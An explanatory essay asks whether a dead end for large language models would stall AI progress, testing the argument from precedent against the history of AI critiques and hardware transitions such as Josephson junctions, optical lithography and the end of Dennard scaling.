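# Would AI progress stall if the current approach proved a dead end? The evidence from past failures in computing

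## What would it mean for AI to reach a dead end?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as translating a text, playing chess, diagnosing an illness or writing a program. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried several approaches (families of methods that share a basic idea). For decades the leading approach was to write rules for the machine to follow. Most of today's best-known systems, including ChatGPT, are large language models (LLMs), which instead learn from very large collections of text. The companies that build them often name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their goal. Definitions of AGI vary; here it means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

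Some researchers doubt that LLMs can ever get that far, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the learning methods behind LLMs. A common reply is that it would hardly matter if they were right, because computing has dropped many failed ideas and kept advancing. That reply can be true or false depending on what "failed", "advancing" and "dead end" mean, since each term has several possible meanings.

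### Neural networks, language models and scaling

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit holds a number and passes it on, and the strength of each connection determines how much that number counts when it arrives. Some units take in the input, such as the dots of a photograph, and others give the output, such as the word "cat". The connection strengths determine which input leads to which output, and nobody writes rules for this. As the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explains in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the designer supplies "a history of training input-output pairs", and the network adjusts itself until it maps the inputs onto the outputs. To do this, a training procedure compares each output with the right answer, shifts every strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times.

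An LLM is a very large neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece that might follow, then adjusts the strengths of its connections based on the piece that did. Because the text already contains the answers, nobody has to label anything, and training can draw on a large share of what people have written on the internet. This first and broadest stage is called pretraining. Later stages make the model usable for conversation or reward it for working through problems correctly.

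Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that estimates how relevant each piece of the input is to every other piece. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". A transformer can work out that "it" means the road in the first case and the chicken in the second. The article also conjectures that predicting text happened to be a task of the right difficulty, because a network has to learn a good deal about the world a text describes to continue it well.

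Scaling means improving large language models (LLMs) by adding compute (the amount of calculation), data and parameters (the values adjusted during training). If LLMs are a dead end for AGI, no amount of scaling will turn them into AGI.

### The argument from precedent

Put as numbered premises, the common reply goes like this:

1. Approaches in computing have often failed or run into limits.
2. Overall progress continued, because other approaches took over.
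3. AI today is like those earlier cases in the ways that matter.
4. So a dead end in the current approach would not halt AI.

People rarely say the third premise aloud, though the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

For the first two, *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* offers a tidy sequence. Programs that searched through possible moves had no knowledge of the real world. Expert systems added some by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists, but extracting the rules by hand became the bottleneck. Programs that learned rules from data removed that bottleneck, but people still had to translate images and notes into features the machine could use. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, learned the features as well. This is a good account of what stopped each approach. But a history of how the field reached its present state leaves out approaches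 that led nowhere, so every failure in it has a successor.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes a bolder version of the argument, that even if AGI needs a new approach, the wait may be short. Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted some number of years will probably last about as many more. The transformer is nine years old, so the median estimate for the next advance of that size is nine more years. In the usual form of the rule, after $a$ years without a comparable advance, the chance of waiting more than $t$ further years is $a/(a+t)$. That gives a 25% chance of an advance within $a/3$ years, which is three years for an advance as big as the transformer and about five for one as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

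Alexander adds that fields gain researchers as they age, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. But the landmarks he lists are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years apart: the multi-layer network in 1967, deep learning in 2010, and later advances in 2017, 2022 and 2024. The field may really have sped up that much, or recent steps may look like landmarks because they are recent. Either way, an argument from precedent has to include the 43-year wait.

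### Which progress?

"Progress" in the second premise might mean hardware performance, the capability of AI systems, the amount of research, or the amount of funding. One of these can stall while others keep growing.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, described a field in which money and research activity had continued while capability, at least by his measure, had stalled. Five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation in ten years. By his account, they had mainly gained a deeper knowledge of how complicated syntax and meaning are. In chess, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a reduced board. The only improvement he could see nine years later was that machines now played poorly on a full board. Dreyfus was a critic of the field, and the full board was a harder problem than he acknowledged.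 Conversely, technical work may continue with little money during an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest.

So the argument can hold for one kind of progress and fail for another. If someone supports the second premise with data on calculations per dollar and then draws a conclusion about AGI, their evidence and conclusion are about different kinds of progress.

### Dead ends, stalls and gaps

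An approach is a dead end for a stated goal if it cannot reach that goal no matter how much work people put into it. The definition has to include the goal because an approach can work for one goal and not another. Hand-written rules, for example, were good enough for tax planning and configuring computers but could still be a dead end for common sense.

Dead ends in this strict sense are very hard to prove. Dreyfus wrote in 1992 that AI built on facts and rules had "reached a dead end", but he granted in the same passage that nobody had shown it to be impossible. People can, however, observe a stall, a period in which a measured trend stops or falls far below its earlier rate. Quite different futures can follow a stall. In his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who had worked on machine translation, wrote that Dreyfus took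 the slow progress of AI as a sign of impenetrable barriers, while others could take it as normal for very hard problems.

Progress can stall even if the approach still works, because companies or governments may deliberately pause training, perhaps for safety reasons. When work resumes after a pause, the old methods continue to produce gains, which they would not do at a dead end. Progress looks flat on a chart in both cases, so an investor or a minister can't tell which has happened without knowing what the researchers were doing at the time.

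The gap is the number of years from when a leading approach stops improving to when a successor overtakes it. It ends when the successor overtakes the old approach, rather than when the successor is invented, because a new idea may exist for a long time before it beats the old one at anything.

What happens to the old approach also varies. Researchers may abandon it, as they gave up the hope that a complete set of hand-written grammar rules would let machines understand language. A later approach may absorb it as a component. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combines neural networks with the search through possible moves that dominated early AI. An approach may also revive after lying dormant for a long time. Frank Rosenblatt worked on neural networks in the late 1950s, and a two-volume book about them had 6,000 back orders on the day it went on sale in 1986, as Dreyfus recounted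 in 1992. Other technologies reach a physical limit. Howard Aiken's computer of 1944 calculated with about 3,000 telephone relays, switches whose moving parts limited their speed. Vacuum tubes, which switch without moving parts, replaced them.

Some of these fates are better precedents than others. An approach that revives was not a dead end, so neural networks can't count both as a failure that computing survived and as the new idea that rescued it. When an approach is absorbed into another, researchers can still use its results, which should shorten the gap before progress resumes. Engineers can often calculate a physical limit in advance and prepare a replacement, but nobody knows how to calculate the limit of learning from text.

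### The first-step fallacy

The best-known warning against mistaking early success for progress towards a distant goal comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and linguist. Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By 1960 he thought that researchers had misread their early results. In a passage that Dreyfus quoted in 1965, he wrote that they had solved many problems rather quickly and come to feel that a working system was close. But those were the simplest problems, and "the 'few' remaining problems were the harder ones--very hard indeed".

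Bar-Hillel later named the mistake "the fallacy of the first step". Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) retells his argument that the distance from not doing a thing to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from there to doing it right. His example, in a talk of October 1967, was that six or seven good opening moves don't show that a computer can play chess. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had told the same audience about a program by Richard Greenblatt that played like a talented person with two years' experience, and Bar-Hillel admitted in his talk that he seemed to have been mistaken. He later went to MIT and played against the program. It made standard moves until he tried something unorthodox on the tenth move, then calculated for a minute and a half and blundered.

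Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology on AI, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied in 1965, with an image that has lasted, that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He saw two possible explanations for the field's difficulties. Researchers might be moving along a continuum, as when an object nears the speed of light and each further gain in speed takes more energy. Or they might face a discontinuity, like the man in the tree, who cannot reach the moon by climbing higher. Dreyfus thought they faced a discontinuity. Feigenbaum and Feldman had objected that no one had demonstrated any insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus rewrote their sentence as if a fifteenth-century alchemist had said it, to show that it could be true and still be of little help.

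The fallacy is real, but it shows only that early success is weak evidence of final success, not that it is evidence of failure. Progress in chess turned out to be continuous. Programs that searched ahead through possible moves, on far faster machines, beat the world champion in 1997. Papert answered Dreyfus at length in a memo of January 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a forum post, restates the idea with Mount Everest in place of the tree. A commenter there described the opposite error of working directly on the real problem without success, when work on neighbouring problems would have revealed its key parts.

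Machine translation is a better example of the kind of dead end Dreyfus described. In 1963, Oettinger still listed choosing the right word from context as an unsolved problem. LLMs now handle a great deal of context, using a method that takes little from the mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s.

Retellings often leave out how Dreyfus ended. He wrote that things would have moved in a more promising direction if the man had come down from the tree and gone to work on fire and the wheel. He also noted that people did eventually make gold from lead, after three hundred years by his count, once they had left alchemy for chemistry and then for the atomic nucleus. This grants the first two premises of the argument from precedent, that one approach failed and that a different one reached the goal.

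### What a late successor costs

A simple model shows how much depends on the gap. A single technology often improves slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limit. Plotted over time this makes an S-curve, and the usual formula for it is

$$P(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

where $P$ is performance at time $t$, $L$ is the ceiling, $m$ is the moment when performance reaches half the ceiling, and $k$ sets how steep the climb is.

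As a hypothetical example, three technologies have ceilings of 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Each starts at 1% of its ceiling and reaches 99% of it ten years later, so $k \approx 0.92$ and $m$ is five years after arrival. If they arrive ten years apart, the first climbs from 1 to 99 by the time the second starts at 100, and performance grows about a millionfold in 30 years, an average of about 58% a year. Growth within each decade is very uneven, because the first technology gains 147% in its first year and 1.5% in its tenth.

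Now let the third technology come ten years late.

| Year | Third technology on time | Third technology ten years late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 100 | about 100 |
| 20 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 30 | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| 40 | – | about 1,000,000 |

Growth still averages about 41% a year over the 40 years, so it is accurate to say that progress survived the failure of two technologies. But the total gain from year 20 to year 30 was about 1%. A long-run average can't settle whether a dead end would produce a stall, because it can hide a decade with almost no growth.

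The model is also generous in assuming that each new technology starts at the old one's ceiling. Suppose instead that the second technology starts from 1, as the first did, with the same steepness. It then needs about five years to reach 100, so there is a five-year gap even if someone invents it the day the first one stops improving. To avoid the gap, its developers would have had to start five years early, when the old technology was improving fastest and seemed least in need of replacement.

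Alexander's forecast depends on the generous assumption. If scaling hits a wall, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies try ideas they already have, after which scaling continues "from wherever it left off". He reasons that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the companies have already done. This seems right for compute, since a new approach could use the same machines if they suit its calculations. It is less clear for what LLMs have learned in pretraining, because a very different design might have to relearn some of it from the start.

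## Did computing power stop growing when hardware technologies failed?

The argument from precedent looks strongest in hardware. Engineers have built calculating machines out of gear wheels, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors, and a calculation now costs a tiny fraction of what it cost in 1850. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) quantifies that history. Its figures support the second premise of the argument, that overall progress continued, but give much less support to the usual explanation, that a new technology was ready each time an old one reached its limits.

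### The price of a calculation since 1850

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measured the computing power of a clerk with a pencil and a modern PC on the same scale. A clerk who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit. Early machines could do little except add, so he rated them by their addition time and assumed that they multiplied by repeated addition. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that also counts memory and the time needed to get data in and out. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as compressing files, playing chess and recognising faces.

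He then estimated the hourly cost of each machine, most of which is capital. A $1,000 machine used for 2,000 hours a year costs about $200 a year in interest and depreciation, at 10% each, or ten cents an hour. He added the running costs and divided by the machine's computing power to get a price per unit of computing.

Linking so many different measures of computing power into one index could have distorted the result, so Nordhaus checked it. A colleague had a Dell PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this simple test, the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, compared with 410 billion times by the index.

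Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with almost all of the fall coming after the Second World War. The best pre-war machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, and Nordhaus thinks computing had until then improved about as fast as the rest of the economy. His statistical test dates the change in trend to 1944, although it can't distinguish that year from the years around it.

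The early data are poor. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable figures for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. But a factor of three equals only about two and a half years of progress at the post-war rate, so errors of this size can't explain the break.

| Years | Main technologies in Nordhaus's data | Yearly fall in cost | Ten years at that rate divide the cost by |
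|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | hand, mechanical, electromechanical, relays | 0.6% | 1.06 |
| 1945–55 | vacuum tubes | 45% | 91 |
| 1955–65 | vacuum tubes, then transistors | 43% | 70 |
| 1965–75 | transistors, first microprocessors | 36% | 38 |
| 1975–85 | transistors, then microprocessors | 22% | 9 |
| 1985–95 | microprocessors | 74% | 1,700 |
| 1995–2006 | microprocessors | 61% | 440 |

The yearly rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 69% halves the cost every year. The integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, appears in Nordhaus's list as the microprocessor rather than as a separate stage. A microprocessor is a whole processor on a single chip.

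### Did a new technology take over each time?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, treated this history as something like a law. In his account, computing went from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one neared its limit, the next took over, and exponential growth continued. If he is right, the end of any one technology hardly matters. Critics objected that Kurzweil had chosen which machines to plot, and that picking the outstanding machines of each period is likely to produce a smooth curve.

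Nordhaus offers a fairer test, because he included all 253 devices for which he could find basic price and performance data. As in Kurzweil's account, the cost of computing kept falling through every change of technology after 1945. But Nordhaus's figures don't show a smooth curve, because the cost hardly fell before 1945, even as inventors moved from hand calculation to mechanical and then electromechanical machines.

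Growth was also uneven after the war. The slowest post-war decade in the table was 1975–85, when microprocessors were replacing older designs, so it could contain a small gap of the kind that overlapping S-curves produce. Nordhaus couldn't determine when the slowdown began or what caused it. Part of it may come from a change in the mix of machines. The typical computer in his data was only twice as fast in the 1980s as in the 1970s, but its cost per calculation was about one-twelfth as high, as one would expect if many cheap personal computers had joined the sample. That would explain slow growth in speed better than it would explain a slow fall in cost per calculation.

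A bigger problem for Kurzweil's account is that, as Nordhaus points out, three decades of gains came from improving one underlying technology, the stored-program design of 1946 running on microprocessors descended from Intel's 4004 of 1971. At the rates in the table, the cost of a calculation fell about 240,000-fold from 1945 to 1975, while the industry went from tubes to transistors to the first microprocessors. It then fell about 12-million-fold from 1975 to 2006, mostly on microprocessors. The transistor also didn't revive a stalled field, since costs were already falling by more than 40% a year when it arrived.

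So the hardware record contains fewer examples of a new technology taking over from a failed one than the argument from precedent requires. Nordhaus could only include machines that somebody had finished and priced, so evidence of failure has to come from technologies that never reached that stage, or reached it too late to matter.

### IBM's superconducting computer

IBM spent more than 25 years trying to build computers from superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when very cold. It began with the cryotron, a switch that Dudley Buck of MIT presented in 1955. Buck wound a niobium wire around a tantalum wire. A current in the niobium creates a magnetic field that stops the tantalum from superconducting, so one current can switch another. By the end of 1956 IBM had about 100 people on the project, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, later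 paid for part of it.

*Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) recounts that the company never learned to make the thin films reliably, and that some cryotrons ran up to 100 times slower than expected. IBM gave up in 1965, when forecasts of cost and performance no longer compared well with those for magnetic memories.

By then Juri Matisoo, also at IBM, was working on a much faster switch, the Josephson junction. It consists of two superconductors separated by an insulating layer thin enough for pairs of electrons to tunnel through. Up to a certain current, the junction has no voltage across it. A magnetic field can push it into a second state, with a voltage of a few thousandths of a volt, and the two states can represent 0 and 1. Matisoo's junction of 1966 switched in less than a billionth of a second. It also used very little power, which mattered because heat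 limits how tightly engineers can pack circuits.

*Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) describes how the project grew. The NSA agreed in 1972 to pay about a quarter of the costs because it hoped for a machine fast enough to break Soviet codes. At its peak in the early 1980s, the project had about 125 staff and cost about $20 million a year. In 1978 Matisoo told Physics Today that he hoped for computers 10 to 50 times as powerful as IBM's fastest machine on the market. Silicon would improve in the meantime, but Wilhelm Anacker, who led the project, expected heat to limit its progress.

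Two years later IBM asked Emerson Pugh, a physicist and manager, to assess how the two technologies would compare over the next 15 years. His committee estimated that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip of the same power. It also found that engineers had shrunk silicon circuits without the severe heat problems that the Josephson project had counted on. Robert Gunther-Mohr, another IBM physicist, estimated that the speed advantage would be threefold at most and thought this too little to justify the project as it stood. Twelve of the 15 members of an IBM task force voted to cancel the project at the end of 1980.

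Joseph Logue, one of the three who wanted to go on, argued that bad management had made it impossible to tell whether the technology was at fault, and he got two years to find out. Project veterans whom Mody interviewed mostly reject Logue's criticism of his predecessor, though they admit that basic decisions, such as whether to use lead or niobium, had stayed open for a long time. In 1983 IBM announced the end of the project. According to Physics Today in 1986, the company cited silicon's rapid improvement and its own designers' struggle to produce a cache, the fast memory that a processor needs close by.

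This was a commercial failure but probably not a dead end in the strict sense. Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory carried on and later claimed to have built a complete Josephson computer. Tech Monitor reported that it had four chips and 26,000 niobium-based junctions, and that the laboratory said it ran a billion instructions a second on a fraction of the usual power.

A little arithmetic explains why a working device wasn't enough. If a new technology starts out $A$ times as good as the old one, and the old one improves at a logarithmic rate $g$ while the new one stands still, the lead lasts for

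$$T = \frac{\ln A}{g}$$

years. Nordhaus's average rate since 1945 is 45% a year. At that rate the 10- to 50-fold advantage that Matisoo hoped for would have lasted five to nine years, and Gunther-Mohr's factor of three about two and a half. This is only a rough guide, since Nordhaus measured cost and IBM compared speed, and Josephson chips would have improved too. Still, a lead of two and a half years is a poor return on a project that took almost twenty.

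The formula also implies that as $g$ approaches zero, even a small advantage lasts indefinitely. Josephson computing lost to a technology that was improving fast, and its failure couldn't stop computing power from growing because computing had never depended on it. The argument from precedent is about what happens when the leading approach fails, so such cases are weaker evidence than they first appear.

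### Bubble memory and gallium arsenide

Magnetic bubble memory was meant to replace the disk, at least for some uses. It held data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film. A rotating magnetic field moved the spots along tracks past a sensor, so the device needed no spinning parts, and the spots stayed in place when the power went off. Companies including Texas Instruments and Intel sold bubble chips, hoping to fill the gap between fast, expensive memory chips and slow, cheap magnetic disks. But a computer had to wait for the right spot to reach the sensor, and the gap narrowed as disk makers packed more data onto each disk and chipmakers cut the price of silicon memory. Bubble chips ended up in niches such as factory machinery, where dust and vibration could ruin a disk.

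Gallium arsenide was a rival to silicon, and the 1986 article in Physics Today listed it beside Josephson junctions as a candidate for the next generation of computers. Electrons move more easily through it than through silicon, so its transistors can switch faster. Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, chose it for his Cray-3. But Mody explains that silicon succeeded partly because silicon dioxide, a good insulator, grows on it readily. Gallium arsenide lacks this advantage and is also brittle.

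While Cray's company worked on its gallium arsenide chips, silicon got faster and other designers learned to build supercomputers from large numbers of cheap silicon processors. The company installed one Cray-3 and went bankrupt in 1995, though gallium arsenide succeeded in other uses, such as the radio circuits of mobile phones. Makers of Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programs, had lost to ordinary processors a few years before the bankruptcy.

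### A limit that kept moving

Anacker's forecast that heat would hold silicon back was one of many predictions of trouble for the material. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) studied a series of these predictions about optical lithography, the method used to print circuits onto silicon. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The factory strips away the exposed coating and uses what remains as a stencil, and may repeat this 20 times for one chip. Finer patterns make faster and cooler circuits. Experts had been predicting the end of the method since 1977, but it still dominated the industry when Henderson wrote.

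They had good physics on their side. The finest detail that a lens can print is

$$R = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (the numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and $k_1$ depends on the optics and the coating. In 1977 experts took $k_1$ to be about 1. A bigger lens prints finer detail, but it also reduces the depth of focus, the margin within which the image stays sharp:

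$$D = k_2\,\frac{\lambda}{NA^2}, \qquad k_2 = 0.5$$

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus ($D$) three times the size of the finest detail ($R$), which requires a numerical aperture of $NA = k_2/(3k_1)$, or about 0.167. With that aperture, the usual light of the time (436 nanometres) could print details of 2.6 micrometres, and the shortest wavelength that experts thought practical (240 nanometres) could print details of 1.44 micrometres. Anything finer seemed to need X-rays or electron beams, and experts expected one or the other to take over before the end of the 1980s.

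The equations were right, but several of the values used in them reflected the factory technology of 1977. The machines then in use focused light with mirrors, which are hard to build with an aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and Nikon and Canon soon made lenses much larger than anyone had expected. Chipmakers also learned to work with a depth of focus equal to the finest detail, which raised the permissible aperture to 0.5 and lowered the limit to 0.48 micrometres. Better coatings and tighter process control reduced $k_1$ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. Henderson concludes that the supposed physical limit consisted largely of assumptions about other people's work that were so familiar that nobody examined them.

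All this made it hard for the replacements to compete. The designers of the first X-ray machines aimed for details of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by the time Henderson wrote, they needed about 0.1 micrometres. X-ray masks were also more fragile than optical masks and had to be the same size as the finished pattern, while optical masks could be five times larger. According to the trade site SemiWiki, X-ray printing also needed a synchrotron, a kind of particle accelerator, as its source. IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography. Electron beams narrow enough to draw fine detail took too long to cover a wafer.

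The experts whom Henderson cited in 1994 set a new limit of 0.2 micrometres and expected optical lithography to be replaced within three or four years. They were wrong too. Optics & Photonics News' *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* quotes a leading expert who said in early 2002 that, without a major invention, the 45-nanometre generation of chips would need a different technology. The industry reached that generation with optical lithography. In a 2026 workshop abstract, Goossens puts $k_1$ below 0.30 for the most demanding layers that chipmakers still print with ultraviolet light. The lower $k_1$ alone makes details more than three times as fine as the 1977 calculation allowed.

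The successor that eventually arrived was extreme ultraviolet light. In December 2002 Hogan reported that the industry expected to use it, at a wavelength of 13.4 nanometres, by the end of that decade, but it came into mass production only in the late 2010s. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes it as the only winner among the many technologies proposed. The forecasters of 1977 were right that chipmakers would eventually need much shorter wavelengths. However, they were off by about thirty years on the date and backed the wrong replacements.

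This case shows that experts with a correct equation can announce a dead end decades too early, but not how often they do. Henderson chose lithography because its long life was surprising, and she grants that the S-curve describes many other industries well in hindsight. She also notes that if X-ray lithography had taken over on schedule, everyone would have read the history as proof that the limit was real. Such forecasts are also hard to judge because companies act on them. If enough money moves from the old technology to its expected replacement, the old one will stop improving whether or not it had reached a limit.

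### What it cost to keep going

Optical lithography was part of a larger effort to keep up with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he predicted that this would continue for another ten years. The doubling later slowed to about once every two years but continued for decades. Moore's law is only an observed trend, so people had to work to keep it going.

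Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much work that was. They treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their productivity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. To maintain that rate for about 45 years, the industry had to double its research workforce every ten or eleven years.

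Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, responding to an earlier version of the paper that estimated a 25-fold increase, found it odd to call this a decline. After 25 doublings a chip is about 33 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as much density as the first did, with only 25 times as many people. By that count, each researcher achieves over a million times more than before. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", and economists don't have to treat steady percentage growth as normal. But anyone who says that computing kept its trend through every failure is talking about percentage growth, so the 18-fold increase is the right measure of how much more research effort the trend required.

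Growth can therefore slow because the number of researchers stops rising, even if no technology fails. The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that falling research productivity must explain a large part of the recent slowdown in computing power. Physical limits also played a part, as Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, about when processor clock speeds stopped rising. Even leaving those limits aside, a research workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would need about 36 years at today's productivity to achieve a doubling that takes two years under Moore's law.

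## Which trend in computing did slow down, and what took its place?

For about thirty years, shrinking transistors made chips faster as well as denser. In the mid-2000s the speed gains stopped, although the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. This is the strongest counterexample in the hardware record to the claim that computing always keeps its pace, because a leading trend failed and has not recovered.

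The trend that slowed was the growth in how fast a single processor could run a program one instruction after another. Much of that growth came from rising clock frequency, which is the number of steps a processor takes per second (a billion for a one-gigahertz processor).

### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

A transistor on a chip is a switch. A voltage on one part of it, the gate, lets current flow through the rest, and every switch moves a little electric charge. The power this takes is

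$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the capacitance (the charge the transistor holds per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the frequency.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out what happens if engineers reduce a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by the same factor. They made transistors to two designs, one a fifth the size of the other, and found that the two behaved almost identically once they rescaled the voltages and currents by a factor of five. Engineers now call this method Dennard scaling.

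A typical new generation of chips cut dimensions to 0.7 of their old size, so each transistor took up about half the area. Capacitance depends on the area of the gate divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it, so it fell to 0.49/0.7, or 0.7. The voltage fell to 0.7 as well, and the smaller transistor could switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power was then

$$0.7C \times (0.7V)^2 \times 1.4f \approx 0.5\,CV^2f$$

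Each transistor used half the power and took up half the area, so the chip ran no hotter per square millimetre. Chipmakers could fit twice as many transistors, each 40% faster, on a chip of the same size without producing more heat.

If the voltage stays where it was, the sum comes out differently:

$$0.7C \times V^2 \times 1.4f \approx CV^2f$$

Each transistor now uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Even if designers keep the frequency the same, the heat per square millimetre rises by about 40%.

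The supply voltage did stop falling, for a reason that Dennard and his co-authors had noticed in 1974. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but some current still flows below it. That current falls exponentially as the voltage drops, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold too, and then more current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. In 1974 this leakage mainly worried memory chip designers.

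Thirty years later, leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is switched off, had become a widespread concern. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, estimated that leakage rises tenfold for each cut of about 0.1 volts in the threshold voltage, so lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would multiply leakage by about a hundred. They judged that fast chips had reached a limit at the 90-nanometre generation, which ran on supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, and that cutting the supply voltage further would raise the total power needed for a given performance.

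The gate insulator had become too thin as well. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), leakage became serious at a thickness of about seven atoms. Chipmakers got around this in 2007 with a new hafnium-based insulator, which is one reason transistors could keep shrinking. They found no comparable fix for the voltage.

The industry had also never followed the recipe exactly. It kept 5-volt supplies for as long as it could, and over many generations the voltage fell only with the square root of the transistor's length. By the formula above, heat per square millimetre therefore rose by about 40% a generation. Chips of the 1980s ran cool enough to tolerate the increase, but by 2004 there was little room for more heat.

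### The end of Intel's race for gigahertz

Intel had built its main product around clock frequency. The Pentium 4 split each instruction into many short stages so that the clock could run faster, and its planned successor, Tejas, was to go further. On May 7, 2004, Intel dropped Tejas and a related server chip, Jayhawk (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). It would instead make dual-core chips, which have two complete processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon.

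Intel spokesman Bill Kircos told eWeek that the company cancelled Tejas because dual-core chips would be ready sooner than planned, leaving customers little time to adopt it. He denied that engineering trouble was involved, according to IT World Canada, which also cited reports that Tejas chips used even more power than the Pentium 4 then on sale. Within two weeks Intel had acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a digest of a New York Times report. In the same report, Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said that classical scaling was dead.

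Intel took a few more months to give up its clock-speed targets. In September its president told developers that all future designs would have several cores, but that they would also see more gigahertz over time (Otellini, 2004, *Keynote Transcript*). Five weeks later, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4* (Hachman, 2004) reported that the company would not release the 4-gigahertz chip it had promised. According to Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*, Intel's chief executive apologised for this to a crowd of 4,000, and a marketing manager insisted that the company could have reached 4 gigahertz. He was probably right, but each increase in clock speed produced more heat, and the heat had become too much for a desktop computer. Two decades later the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 gigahertz, and only in bursts, whereas they would have passed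 100 if clock speeds had risen 40% every two years.

Intel could change direction quickly because it already had the Pentium M, a laptop chip designed to save battery power. The chip did more work per clock cycle at a lower frequency, and Intel's later desktop processors were derived from it.

### How much did single processors slow down?

The growth rates come from a chart by John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote a standard textbook on processor design. The chart shows the best benchmark scores of each year since the late 1970s. The rates after 2003 come from later versions of it.

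| Years | Yearly gain in speed | Ten years at that rate multiply speed by |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to mid-1980s | 25% | 9 |
| Mid-1980s to 2003 | 52% | 66 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 8 |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 3 |
| 2015–2018 | 3% | 1.3 |

With the yearly gains compounded, a 2018 processor was about nine times as fast as one from 2003. At the pre-2003 rate of improvement, it would have been more than 500 times as fast.

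Besides heat, wasted work was a problem. Designers had reached gains of 52% a year by making processors work on several instructions at once, which requires predicting what the program will do next. A processor with 15 stages that starts four instructions per step may have 60 in progress, and about 15 of those are branches, where the program could go either way. To waste no more than a tenth of its work, the processor has to predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time, since 0.993 to the fifteenth power is 0.9. Few programs are that predictable. On one Intel processor, about 19% of the instructions were wasted, and wasted instructions also produce heat. Hennessy (2020) lists this inefficiency and the end of Dennard scaling among the causes of the change.

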